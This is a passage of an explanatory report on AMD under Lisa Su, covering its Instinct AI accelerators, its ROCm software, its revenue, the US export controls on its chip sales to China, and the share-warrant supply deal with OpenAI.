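# AMD under Lisa Su: AI accelerators, export controls and supply deals with AI labs

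## How AMD under Lisa Su came to build AI accelerators, 2014 to 2026

Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) is an American company that designs computer chips but owns no chip factories. TSMC of Taiwan makes its leading processors, and other firms build them into PCs, game consoles, servers and supercomputers. For most of its history AMD was the smaller rival of Intel in central processors (CPUs), the general-purpose chips that run ordinary software. Since the end of 2023 it has also been the main challenger to Nvidia in AI accelerators, processors for the large matrix calculations used in AI. AMD developed its accelerators from its graphics processors (GPUs) and sells them under the Instinct brand.

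Lisa Su has been AMD's chief executive since October 2014 and its chair since 2022. She holds a doctorate in electrical engineering from MIT, where she studied a then unproven way of building transistors on a layer of insulator. At IBM she helped replace aluminum with copper in the wiring of chips, and she was chief technology officer of Freescale Semiconductor before she joined AMD in 2012. Her senior colleagues include Mark Papermaster, who became AMD's chief technology officer in 2011, and Jean Hu, the chief financial officer.

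### The turnaround that paid for AI

AMD's shares traded at about $3 when Su took over, and the company was close to bankruptcy. It had almost no presence in data-center processors. To reduce costs, AMD had already cut about a quarter of its staff, given up its chip factories, and sold its Austin office and rented it back.

Su simplified the business and concentrated on fast processors and graphics. Some directors wanted AMD to move into low-power phone chips, but she refused, saying the company should stick to what it did well. Meanwhile, the chips inside Microsoft's Xbox One and Sony's PlayStation 4 brought in cash. Products outside the PC made up about 10% of sales when she arrived in 2012 and about 40% by early 2015. A 2016 license of processor designs to a group of Chinese companies brought in another $293 million. In June 2019, the US government put the joint venture behind that deal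 on the Entity List, which bars American firms from supplying a listed company unless they get an exception.

The Zen processor design rescued AMD. Su wanted it to outperform the previous generation by 40%. AMD came to build Zen processors from several small pieces of silicon, called chiplets, in one package. A single flaw can ruin a whole piece of silicon, so using smaller pieces wastes less. Designers can also recombine chiplets into different products. AMD released Zen chips for desktops (Ryzen) and servers (Epyc) in 2017, while Intel's new server processors were running late. By late 2024, AMD held 34% of the market for cloud processors.

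In February 2022 AMD completed its purchase of Xilinx for a reported $49 billion. Xilinx makes chips whose circuits a customer can reconfigure after manufacture. Most of AMD's embedded business came from this acquisition. That business is steady and fairly small. AMD (2026) reported second-quarter embedded revenue of $977 million, out of a company total of $11.5 billion.

The first Instinct cards, in 2017, were little more than AMD's graphics chips packaged for data centers. AMD made a major change with the MI100 in 2020, removing the circuits for drawing images and adding units for matrix arithmetic. The most prominent early customers were national laboratories. Frontier, a supercomputer with AMD processors and accelerators, became the world's fastest in 2022, and another AMD machine overtook it in November 2024. So AMD had a large, working accelerator when demand for AI chips took off in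 2023, but it had gained its experience in scientific simulation, which needs high numerical precision, and with customers who could write much of their own software.

### What the chips do, and why buyers count gigawatts

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Running the model means repeatedly multiplying long lists of inputs by tables of those weights. A CPU has dozens or hundreds of powerful cores that can each do different work, while an accelerator has thousands of simple arithmetic units that do the same multiplication on different numbers at once.

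Training and inference place different demands on the chip. In training, the developer feeds the model enormous amounts of data and adjusts its weights after each batch. This keeps thousands of accelerators busy for weeks, and they must constantly exchange results. Inference means running the finished model. A chatbot produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the accelerator must read the weights from memory again for each token, so its arithmetic units often sit idle while they wait.

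An accelerator's output depends heavily on the size and speed of its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory beside the processor. A model with 70 billion parameters stored at 8 bits, or one byte, each fills 70 gigabytes. The MI300X, AMD's accelerator of 2023, can move 5,300 gigabytes a second, so it can read the whole model about 76 times a second. Each token requires one full reading, so a single user can get at most about 76 tokens a second from one chip. The MI355X of 2025 moves 8,000 gigabytes a second, which raises the ceiling to about 114. Operators get far more total output by serving many users with each reading of the weights, but each user's conversation also takes up memory, so memory size then limits how many users a chip can serve at once.

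Large models do not fit on one accelerator, so the operator splits them across several chips, which must exchange intermediate results many times for each token. Links between servers are much slower than links inside one. A rack-scale system puts dozens of accelerators in a single cabinet on one fast internal network, so software can treat them as one machine. Nvidia sold such racks before AMD did.

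Orders at this scale are measured in gigawatts, the electric power that the installed systems draw. Power is often a data center's scarcest resource, and it is a steadier unit than a count of chips because each generation of chip draws more. An MI300X is rated at 750 watts and an MI355X at 1,400, so one gigawatt could power about 1.3 million of the older chip or 714,000 of the newer. CPUs, networking and cooling also use power, which reduces both numbers considerably.

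### From the MI300X to Helios

The table gives peak figures from the manufacturers' specifications. AMD and Nvidia announced the figures for the MI455X and Rubin before the chips shipped. "Dense" throughput excludes a shortcut that skips zeros and doubles the advertised rate. A petaflop is a million billion operations a second. A trillion parameters at one byte each take 1,000 gigabytes, so the model-size column divides 1,000 by each chip's memory in gigabytes and rounds up to whole chips.

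| AMD accelerator | On sale | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Dense 8-bit throughput | Chips needed to hold 1 trillion parameters | Nvidia chip of the same period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI300X | December 2023 | 192 GB | 5.3 TB/s | 2.6 petaflops | 6 | H100 (80 GB, 3.35 TB/s) |
| MI325X | Late 2024 | 256 GB | 6.0 TB/s | 2.6 petaflops | 4 | H200 (141 GB, 4.8 TB/s) |
| MI350X | June 2025 | 288 GB | 8.0 TB/s | 4.6 petaflops | 4 | B200 (180 GB, 8 TB/s) |
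| MI355X | June 2025 | 288 GB | 8.0 TB/s | 5.0 petaflops | 4 | B200 (180 GB, 8 TB/s) |
| MI455X | Third quarter of 2026 | 432 GB | 19.6 TB/s | 20 petaflops | 3 | Rubin (288 GB, 22 TB/s) |

The same model needs 13 H100s. These counts cover only the model's weights, so in practice an operator needs more chips to hold users' conversations. Memory was AMD's selling point from the start, and a buyer could check it on a data sheet.

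Chiplets let AMD design the MI300X alongside the MI300A, a part for supercomputers that combines six accelerator dies with three CPU dies. For the MI300X, the designers replaced the CPU dies with two more accelerator dies and enlarged the memory, which gave AMD a product for generative AI. Microsoft, Oracle and Meta were among the launch partners. Nvidia still took about 95% of the $32 billion spent on data-center GPUs for AI in the third quarter of 2024.

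The MI325X kept the same arithmetic units and added memory. With the MI350 series, AMD moved to a newer TSMC process and added support for 4-bit and 6-bit numbers, which let an operator shrink a model further with some loss of accuracy. The trillion-parameter model fits on two MI355Xs at 4 bits. The MI355X has the same design as the MI350X but runs at a higher clock speed and uses 40% more power. When AMD set out its strategy in November 2025, it called the MI350 series the fastest-ramping product in its history and promised to follow it with the Helios rack in the third quarter of 2026.

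AMD got most of the skills it needed for Helios by buying other companies. In March 2025 it acquired ZT Systems, which designs and builds computing infrastructure for the largest cloud companies, and it sold ZT's manufacturing business later that year. AMD launched Helios on July 23, 2026. According to the announcement, AMD's *AAI 2026* (2026), each rack holds 72 MI455X accelerators and 18 Epyc CPUs, with AMD's own Pensando networking between them. Each accelerator has 432 gigabytes of HBM, so a rack has about 31 terabytes, enough to hold the 8-bit weights of thirty models with a trillion parameters each.

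AMD met its target date for the MI455X. Su told analysts in November that volume shipments had begun in the third quarter and that the first customers, including several of the large AI labs, already had racks running (Kovar, 2026, *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*). She also claimed a lead over the competing system in memory bandwidth, although AMD did not lead on the pre-launch figures in the table. The MI500 series should follow in 2027 and the MI600 in 2028.

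### Software, the main weakness

These figures matter little unless software can use the hardware. Nvidia has offered CUDA, its system for programming GPUs, since 2007, and a generation of researchers learned on it. Much of its value lies in libraries of routines that Nvidia's engineers have tuned by hand for each chip. AMD's counterpart, ROCm, is open source. CUDA code must be converted to run on AMD chips, and AMD supplies a tool for this. Most AI developers work in PyTorch, a framework that works with either system, so in principle the choice of chip should not matter to them, but those who used AMD's chips ran into bugs and slow routines.

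The clearest outside measurement of the gap dates from December 2024, when the research firm SemiAnalysis published the results of five months of training tests on the MI300X and on Nvidia's H100 and H200. The MI300X was rated at 1,307 teraflops with 16-bit numbers and the Nvidia chips at 989. In plain matrix multiplication, SemiAnalysis measured about 620 teraflops on the MI300X, or 47% of its rated speed, and about 720 on the Nvidia chips, or 73%. The firm blamed AMD's software, which it described as immature and full of bugs. Its testers needed special builds from AMD's engineers to get respectable results, while Nvidia's public release worked without modification. SemiAnalysis's founder, Dylan Patel, said Su afterwards spent 90 minutes going through the findings with him and accepted that the software had gaps.

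ROCm 7 followed in September 2025. AMD put its performance gain over the previous major version at about 3.5 times in inference and 3 times in training. Gains of that size from software alone would mean that earlier versions had left much of the chip's capacity unused, roughly as SemiAnalysis had found.

In 2026 AMD introduced ROCm.ai, which gives coding agents such as Claude and Codex the knowledge they need to write and tune programs for AMD hardware. ROCm 10, released in the third quarter, starts large clusters faster and handles faults better during long jobs, according to 东方财富网's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026), a Chinese account of the November call. Su also told analysts that a single engineer at Anthropic, using Claude, had got the company's newest model running on a rack of MI355Xs over one weekend. Anthropic has a large order with AMD, so the example is not neutral evidence. If such work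 really has shrunk from months to days, though, Nvidia's head start in hand-tuned libraries matters less than it did.

AMD claims that Helios, its 2026 rack, delivers up to 30% more inference tokens per dollar than Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack. AMD's own laboratory estimated this figure for one model (Kimi K2 Thinking) with long inputs, using a projected hourly cost for each system. A modest error in the projected costs would erase the lead. AMD also says that the MI455X has 34 times the token throughput of the MI355X on DeepSeek V4 Flash at 4 bits, a figure based partly on measurement. Peak arithmetic speed rose only about fourfold between the two chips, and bandwidth rose by less, so most of the gain must come from the rack's internal network, software or the choice of operating points.

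The weakest of the July claims is that a smaller card, the MI350P, delivers "up to" 4.2 times the tokens per second per dollar of the competition. That is the best ratio from nine load levels in a comparison with Nvidia's older H200 NVL. The footnote lists prices for the AMD server and for a server with a different Nvidia card, but not for the H200 server. Customers' own workloads on Helios will be better evidence than any of the July claims. So far Su has described those workloads as showing "very strong performance".

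### Revenue, and how much of it is AI

AMD's sales have grown quickly regardless of its benchmark results. AMD (2026) reported revenue of $34.6 billion for 2025. Revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $13.4 billion, up 45% from a year earlier, and data center revenue was $8.546 billion, up 97% (Blackwood, 2026). The data center segment's operating profit rose from $1.07 billion to $2.88 billion. Its revenue rose by about $4.2 billion while the whole company's rose by $4.1 billion, so combined revenue from the rest of the business fell slightly. The $4.3 billion in data center revenue that AMD reported for the third quarter of 2025 included no shipments to China of the MI308, its accelerator for that market.

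The 97% growth is for the whole segment, which combines AI accelerators with Epyc server processors, and AMD does not publish a dollar figure for each. On the November call, according to 东方财富网, the company forecast that AI revenue in the data center would overtake server CPU revenue in the fourth quarter. Server processors were therefore still the larger business in the third quarter, when Helios began to ship, and accelerators brought in at most half of the segment's $8.5 billion, or about $4.3 billion. Su also said that server sales to cloud companies and to other enterprises had each more than doubled. If server sales grew by more than 100% and the segment by 97%, the rest of the segment, which is mainly accelerators, grew by less than 97%.

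AI was behind much of the server growth as well. An AI agent calls a model that runs on an accelerator, but it also searches, runs code and operates other programs, and CPUs do that work. Wheatley (2026), in *AMD beats expectations as agentic AI sparks its data center revenue growth*, credits agents with reviving demand for CPUs after years in which AMD had struggled to take AI business from Nvidia. In slides presented in July, AMD (2026) forecast that the accelerator market would grow from about $200 billion in 2025 to $1.4 trillion in 2030, and the data-center CPU market slightly faster, from $26 billion to $220 billion. A seller's forecast of its own market is weak evidence about 2030, but it shows investors where the company plans to spend.

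AMD expects revenue of about $17 billion in the fourth quarter of 2026, which would put it ahead of Intel for the first time, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD expects to outsell Intel in Q4 for the first time*. Su expects revenue to grow by more than 80% in 2027, and Hu said the data center business would be "more than 80% of total company revenue", according to TechSpot's *AMD posts record $13.4 billion revenue as AI boom fuels explosive growth* (2026). With $17 billion in the fourth quarter, revenue for 2026 would be about $52 billion, so the forecasts imply at least $94 billion in 2027, including more than $75 billion from data centers. AMD expects server revenue to double and accelerator revenue to grow even faster.

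Game consoles kept AMD alive a decade ago, but gaming now brings in less than 6% of its revenue. Gaming revenue fell 40% over the year to $773 million, partly because the current generation of consoles is aging and partly because AI data centers are buying up memory, which raises the price of the devices that use AMD's gaming chips.

Whether AMD reaches its 2027 figures depends a good deal on other companies. Demand exceeds supply, and to supply more, AMD needs more wafers and packaging from TSMC and more HBM from the memory makers, at rising prices. Customers also need land and financing for the roughly 3 gigawatts of accelerators AMD plans to deploy in 2027. When an analyst asked on the November call whether they would have both, Su answered that AMD had planned the expansion jointly with its customers and knew which data centers the GPUs were going to.

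## AMD's chips for China and the US government's share of the sales, 2022 to 2026

### Export licenses and the limits of 2022 and 2023

AMD's accelerator sales to China depend on the US Commerce Department. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of goods that companies need a license to export to certain countries. Each license covers a particular product and buyer. The list includes AMD's accelerators even though TSMC makes them in Taiwan, because their design and manufacture rely on American technology. BIS reviews license applications either case by case or under a "presumption of denial", which means it refuses nearly all of them. It can therefore open or close a market by changing its review policy, without changing the list.

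In October 2022 BIS began requiring a license to export an AI chip to China if the chip reached both of two limits. The first was a score of 4,800 for processing, calculated by multiplying the chip's trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the numbers it works on. BIS later named this score total processing performance (TPP). The second was a speed of 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips. AMD's MI250 performs 362 trillion 16-bit operations a second, a TPP of about 5,800, and its links were fast enough to put it over both limits. The older MI100, with a TPP of about 2,950, stayed under them.

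Nvidia responded by selling China chips with slower links but the same computing performance. In October 2023, BIS dropped the link-speed criterion, so any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more required a license. It also restricted some chips below that figure if they had high performance for their silicon area, since a buyer could otherwise combine many small chips. The MI300X has a TPP of about 20,900, more than four times the limit, so AMD needed a much weaker product for China.

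Bloomberg reported in March 2024, citing unnamed people, that AMD had asked the Commerce Department to clear the MI309, a reduced-performance accelerator for China, and that officials had replied it was still too powerful to sell without a license. AMD did sell another reduced-performance accelerator from the MI300 family in China, the MI308.

### The $800 million charge and the 15% agreement

AMD had designed the MI308 to stay within the existing thresholds, but in April 2025 the Trump administration required a license for it anyway. Nvidia received a similar order for its own China chip, the H20, and told investors that the order was based on memory bandwidth and link speed. A low total processing performance (TPP) was therefore no longer enough to avoid a license requirement. A chip with modest computing power can still be good at inference if its memory is fast.

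AMD had MI308 inventory and purchase commitments it could not use, and it took a charge of about $800 million in the second quarter of 2025. Its operating loss that quarter was $134 million (AMD, 2026). Without the charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $666 million. AMD also expected to lose $1.5 billion to $1.8 billion of revenue over the year, according to Quartz's *The new bottleneck in the AI race* (2025).

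In July 2025 the administration said it would start reviewing applications for the MI308 and the H20. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented this as a way to keep China dependent on American technology. Su warned investors that approvals could take "a few quarters", and the Commerce Department had a long backlog.

The following month AMD and Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from MI308 and H20 sales in China in exchange for the licenses. President Trump said he had first asked for 20%. By November AMD had some licenses, but Su still called the situation fluid and left China out of the fourth-quarter forecast, TrendForce reported. At a *Wired* event on December 4, 2025, she said AMD was ready to pay the 15% on its shipments.

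The table sets AMD's disclosures about MI308 sales beside what a 15% share would come to.

| Quarter | MI308 revenue from China | 15% of it |
|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | No figure; AMD took the $800 million charge | – |
| Third quarter of 2025 | None | None |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | About $390 million | About $58.5 million |
| First quarter of 2026 | About $100 million forecast | About $15 million |

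The fourth-quarter sales made up just under 4% of AMD's revenue. AMD also reversed about $360 million of the earlier charge, which reduced the net cost for 2025 to roughly $440 million. Asked in February about the future of the Chinese market, Su said, "We're still waiting" (Sun, 2026, *AMD Returns to China, Reporting $390 Million in Q4 Revenue*). On a call in May, she said AI revenue had slipped from the previous quarter because China had contributed less, but she gave no dollar figure (AMD, 2026, call transcript). It is not clear how much AMD sold to China in the second and third quarters of 2026.

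It is also unclear whether AMD ever paid the 15%. Its announcement of fourth-quarter results lists no payment to the government, but the accounts allow a rough check. The China sales and the reversed charge together added $430 million to AMD's gross profit for the quarter. The reversal accounted for $360 million of that, so the sales contributed about $70 million, a margin of 18%, compared with about 55% on the rest of AMD's business. A payment of $58.5 million, booked as a cost of the sales, would explain part of the difference, but so would a low price or high production costs.

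### The legal objection to the 15%

The Constitution provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The Supreme Court has applied this clause strictly. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), it struck down a harbor charge on exports because the charge rose with the value of the cargo and so did not match the cost of the service. A share of sales revenue has the same defect, and the government provided no service beyond the license.

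The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind the licensing system, also forbids any fee in connection with the submission, processing or consideration of a license application. Even if a court decided that the 15% was not a tax, it would still have to explain why a payment made to obtain a license was not a fee.

The government offered little in reply. The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said in August 2025 that the Commerce Department was still working out the legality and the mechanics. The best available defense was that the companies had agreed to pay, so the money was a term of a bargain. That defense is weak when the other party to the bargain can refuse permission to trade. Without a regulation or a lawsuit, the arrangement's legality was never properly tested. The companies best placed to sue wanted the licenses more than they wanted to keep the 15%, and later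 that August Nvidia told investors that the government had published no regulation to put the arrangement into effect.

### The January 2026 rule and the 25% tariff

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that the US would let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200 and similar chips, and that the government would take 25% of the sales. These chips are far more powerful than AMD's MI308. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) put the licensing change into effect in January, moving the H200, AMD's MI325X and comparable chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

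To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The MI325X performs about 2,615 trillion 8-bit operations a second, and multiplying that by 8 bits gives a TPP of 20,920. This is only 0.4% under the limit, so BIS probably had this chip in mind when it set the threshold. The chip's bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes a second is also under the limit. The MI355X exceeds both limits, with a TPP of about 40,000 at 8 bits and bandwidth of 8,000 gigabytes a second.

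The new policy applies only to exports from the United States. A shipment directly from Taiwan to China still faces a presumption of denial, so AMD has to bring the chips into the US first. An independent American laboratory then tests a sample of the chips to confirm their performance.

Importing the chips into the United States triggers the tariff, which Trump imposed under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962. That section lets a president tax imports on national security grounds. The tariff applies to chips in two narrow bands, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). The H200 falls in the band with TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000. The MI325X falls in the band with TPP between 20,800 and 21,100 and bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200.

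| Chip | TPP at 8 bits | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Within the limits for case-by-case review | In a tariff band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI300X | 20,920 | 5,300 | Yes | No |
| MI325X | 20,920 | 6,000 | Yes | Yes |
| MI355X | About 40,000 | 8,000 | No | No |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,830 | 4,800 | Yes | Yes |

The bands are so narrow that the older MI300X falls between them, so on these figures AMD could apply to sell it to China and owe no tariff. The MI308 is also exempt because it was built to stay under a TPP of 4,800, far below either band.

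If AMD had sold $390 million of MI325Xs in a quarter instead of MI308s, the 25% tariff would have come to $97.5 million, compared with $58.5 million at 15%. This assumes that the chips were declared on import at their sale price; a lower declared value would reduce the tariff.

A tariff is easier to defend in court than a share of export revenue, because the Constitution allows taxes on imports but not on exports. But the proclamation exempts nearly every use inside the US and rules out the usual refund of duty on re-exported goods. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) concludes that in practice the tariff falls on chips meant for China, so a challenger could argue that it is effectively an export tax. Pillsbury also notes that importers can sometimes bring goods in duty-free for testing, under a bond, if they re-export them within a set time. If customs officials accept that route for AI chips,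 the government could collect very little.

The other conditions may be a bigger obstacle than the tariff. An applicant must certify that its exports will not delay orders from American customers or divert factory capacity from chips of the same class or better. It must also describe how the Chinese buyer will secure the chips and screen anyone who uses them remotely. Total exports to China, measured by total processing performance (TPP), may not exceed half of what the company has shipped for use in the US, according to Mortlock, Mosman and colleagues (2026) in *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China*, a note from the law firm Willkie. They quote Senator Elizabeth Warren, who said BIS would "not approve a single license" for the H200 if it applied the rule in good faith, because American demand already far exceeded supply.

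Her reasoning also applies to AMD. The MI325X uses the same type of memory as the MI350 series, which AMD sells to American customers, and Su told analysts in May that "it is a tight memory environment". She also said AMD had secured enough memory to exceed its targets, and a license application would need that kind of assurance.

### The licenses BIS approved

Between December 2025 and May 2026, BIS approved licenses to sell 879,868 chips to China, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies had asked to sell there. These figures come from licensing records that the government normally keeps confidential, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee published on November 19, 2026, in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026).

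EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists four approvals for AMD, each for 75,000 chips.

| Buyer of AMD chips | Connection | Chips approved |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing Zitiao Network Technology | Wholly owned by ByteDance, the owner of TikTok | 75,000 |
| Oriental Power Holdings | Wholly owned by Tencent | 75,000 |
| Beijing DiDi | Ride-hailing company | 75,000 |
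| Kuaishou | Short-video company | 75,000 |

These add up to 300,000 chips, or 34% of everything BIS approved. AMD's full share could be higher, because EconoTimes names the buyers of only 572,000 of the approved chips, including Nvidia's. If all 300,000 are MI325Xs, they have the arithmetic capacity of about 396,000 H200s and would draw 300 megawatts before cooling and other equipment. That is a tenth of the 3 gigawatts AMD plans to deploy worldwide in 2027. If the 50% cap applies to each product separately, as Pillsbury describes it, AMD would need to have shipped at least 600,000 MI325Xs to users in the US to deliver them all.

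The records, dated May 11, 2026, list the transactions as "Approved, not shipped". They would not show deliveries after that date, shipments under amended licenses or shipments through other countries. Some of Nvidia's chips did reach China. The company reported $2.4 billion in quarterly revenue from H200 and related sales there, and says it has since stopped shipping H200s. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) quotes AMD as saying that it "complies with applicable U.S. export control laws and regulations", which does not establish whether it delivered any MI325Xs. AMD's shares fell 7.7% and Nvidia's fell 3.3% on the day of the release.

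The Chinese government may have stopped most of the deliveries itself. Mayer Brown wrote in January 2026 that Chinese customs had reportedly halted Nvidia's H200s at the border, and that officials had told companies not to buy them unless necessary. In November the analyst Patrick Moorhead still attributed the limited sales to Beijing's refusal to authorize imports. Both accounts are mainly about Nvidia, but China has little reason to treat AMD's equivalent chip differently.

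### Subsidiaries abroad and rented chips

Chinese companies can also look for computing power outside China. BIS issued a statement on the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese firms on May 31, 2026, and opinions differ on whether the rules had a gap before then. Pillsbury and Mortlock et al. both read the January rule as keeping the presumption of denial for any buyer with its headquarters or parent company in China, wherever the buyer is located, which suggests there was no gap.

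Exporters did have some reason to be unsure, however. In May 2025 the administration had said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration, but by January 2026 it had neither formally repealed the rule nor replaced it. Mortlock and colleagues described the result as "significant uncertainty" for exporters. Both sides of the dispute may have a point, since a requirement can formally exist while companies doubt that anyone will enforce it.

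Renting time on chips in a third country differs from buying chips because the Chinese company never receives them. BIS issued an interim rule on November 16, 2026, to stop Chinese companies from leasing Nvidia computing power this way. In January, the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to cloud services.

### The case against the sales and the case for them

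Critics point out that an accelerator can be used for almost any kind of AI. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House committee, argues that private Chinese companies buy chips for work that ends up helping the Chinese military, and he wants Congress to review chip exports the way it reviews missile sales. His AI OVERWATCH Act, which his committee approved in January 2026, would give Congress 30 days' notice before BIS issued a license. Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, told the committee that Congress should reverse the policy.

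Critics found new evidence in the licensing records. Chris McGuire, a former US official, pointed out that over 30% of the approved chips were for companies that the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies, and said this raised doubts about whether Commerce had done a serious security review. His figure is correct, as Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD account for 272,000 chips, or 31%. Of AMD's four buyers, only the Tencent subsidiary belongs to that group. The listing is also weaker evidence against the review than it seems, because the Pentagon added some of the companies after BIS had approved their licenses.

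The committee also found that every application from AMD and Nvidia rated the risk of diversion, meaning that chips end up with someone other than the approved buyer, as "low". Because the ratings are all the same, they do not help BIS tell safe buyers from risky ones. AMD is more cautious in its quarterly report to shareholders for mid-2026, which lists among its risks that the company may be unable to control gray-market sales of its products (AMD, 2026). That warning covers all of AMD's products, so it does not contradict the applications.

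Supporters of the sales say China will get AI chips anyway, and the US is better off if Chinese developers build on American ones. Jeffrey Kessler, the BIS under secretary, said that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, called the H200 shipments "a rounding error" next to the whole market and took the one-in-four approval rate as a sign that BIS was being selective. But the rate depends on how much companies request, and a company expecting cuts may request more than it can sell.

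The argument that selling chips to China keeps its developers dependent on American technology fits Nvidia better than AMD. Nvidia's CUDA software ties developers to its hardware, but AMD's ROCm is open source, so a Chinese chipmaker could in principle adapt it to its own processors. Developers who had learned on AMD's chips could then switch to those processors.

The effect of these sales depends on whether American chips would replace Chinese ones or add to them. If Chinese companies bought MI325Xs instead of domestic accelerators, China's own chip industry would lose customers, as Lutnick hopes. If they bought every chip they could get from either source, the sales would give China more computing power. Beijing's instruction to buy American chips only when necessary suggests the second outcome, since it reserves ordinary demand for domestic suppliers and lets imports fill the gaps. It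 also keeps the volume down, which limits both the harm critics fear and the revenue AMD can expect.

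## The supply deals with OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, 2025 to 2026

While its China business was stalled, AMD took very large orders from American AI companies. On October 6, 2025, AMD and OpenAI announced the first of these, under which OpenAI would deploy 6 gigawatts of Instinct accelerators over several chip generations, starting with 1 gigawatt of the MI450 series in the second half of 2026. AMD (2025) expected "tens of billions of dollars in revenue" from the deal. It also gave OpenAI a warrant, the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each.

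OpenAI is bound to purchase only the first of the 6 gigawatts, according to AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025), which disclosed the terms to investors. The warrant is meant to get OpenAI to buy the other five, and its text describes it as "an incentive for OpenAI to make substantial purchases".

### How OpenAI earns the shares

OpenAI receives the shares in batches called tranches. The first tranche vests after AMD delivers the first gigawatt, and the last vests only when purchases reach 6 gigawatts. Purchases by OpenAI's affiliates and by approved third parties count as well as its own.

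Besides the chip purchases, vesting requires AMD's share price to reach a target for each tranche, rising to $600 for the last one, and the stock to pass further performance thresholds. Even after a tranche vests, OpenAI cannot buy the shares until it has met technical and commercial milestones. AMD redacted those milestones and the detailed vesting schedule in the public copy.

The warrant expires on October 5, 2030. OpenAI loses any shares whose conditions have not all been met by then, or sooner if AMD ends the supply agreement for cause. If the first gigawatt is complete around the start of 2027, OpenAI must then take about 1.3 gigawatts a year to earn all the shares.

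At one cent each, all 160 million shares would cost OpenAI $1.6 million. Instead of paying cash, it can give up some of the shares, or about 2,667 of them if the share price were $600.

### What the warrant is worth, and to whom

If the whole warrant vested with AMD's shares at $600, OpenAI would get stock worth $96 billion, or $16 billion per gigawatt. If the price fell to $300 before OpenAI sold, the stock would be worth $48 billion, or $8 billion per gigawatt.

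AMD's forecasts for 2027 allow a rough comparison of this with the price of the chips. They imply at least $75 billion of data center revenue. If server sales double from the third-quarter rate, they would make up about $34 billion of that, leaving about $41 billion for accelerators. AMD plans to deploy roughly 3 gigawatts that year, so accelerator revenue would be about $14 billion a gigawatt. The estimate could easily be off by several billion dollars, but it is close enough to show that at $600 a share, the stock OpenAI earned would be worth about as much as the chips it bought.

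AMD would cover that amount by issuing shares rather than paying cash, which would reduce existing shareholders' stakes in the company. AMD had 1,630,410,843 shares outstanding on January 30, 2026, according to its *Form 10-K* (2026). If it issued 160 million more to OpenAI, OpenAI would own 8.9% of the company, a little less than the 10% reported in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI signs AMD deal for 6GW of AI GPUs*. An investor who had owned 1% of AMD would then own 0.91%.

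Shareholders could still gain far more than they give up. Based on figures RTÉ reported, AMD was worth $267 billion, or about $165 a share, when it signed the deal. At $600 a share, the existing shares would have gained about $700 billion in value, against $96 billion for OpenAI. How good the deal is for shareholders depends on why the price rises. If OpenAI's orders persuade other customers to trust AMD's racks, the warrant may earn shareholders many times what it costs them. But AMD's shares could also reach $600 because of booming server processor sales, and then OpenAI would profit from gains it did little to produce.

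### How AMD books a warrant given to a customer

When a company gives a customer something of value to win its business, accountants generally treat it as a price cut. The two companies agreed to treat the warrant the same way for tax purposes, as "a sales discount or allowance".

Under US accounting rules, AMD estimates the warrant's fair value on the grant date, allowing for the chance that the share price misses its targets. It then subtracts part of that value from revenue as it delivers the chips for which OpenAI earns the shares. Suppose AMD delivers a gigawatt of chips priced at $14 billion, and the related shares were valued at $2 billion on the grant date. AMD reports $12 billion of revenue. If those shares are worth $14 billion by the time OpenAI receives them, AMD's reported revenue is still $12 billion, although its shareholders have given up stock worth as much as the chips.

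AMD's share price at signing limits the total the company can deduct from its OpenAI revenue. At that price, the 160 million shares were worth about $26 billion before any discount for the conditions attached to them, so the deduction can average at most about $4.4 billion a gigawatt.

Later changes in a warrant's value do not alter revenue, but they appear in the accounts if the rules class the warrant as a liability, which the company has to revalue every quarter. AMD's results for the third quarter of 2026 seem to include such a change. 东方财富网 reported a large non-cash fair-value adjustment for customer warrants, which affected AMD's profit under standard accounting rules but not its free cash flow. AMD's operating profit still rose 123% to about $2.8 billion (박, 2026, *AMD, 데이터센터 매출 97%↑…리사 수 "내년 매출 80% 이상 성장*), so most of the adjustment probably came further down the income statement.

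AMD also excludes the adjustment from its "non-GAAP" results, including that quarter's adjusted earnings of $2.09 a share. Excluding it makes sense for judging how well the chip business did, since the adjustment moves with AMD's stock price. But an investor who reads only the adjusted figures will not see the warrants becoming more expensive.

### The deals that followed

Later in October 2025, Oracle's cloud division agreed to deploy an initial 50,000 MI450 accelerators in Helios racks, starting in the third quarter of 2026. AMD described the deployment as the first publicly available cluster of its kind. The order is much smaller than OpenAI's. Even if each chip drew twice the 1,400 watts of an MI355X, 50,000 of them would use only 140 megawatts.

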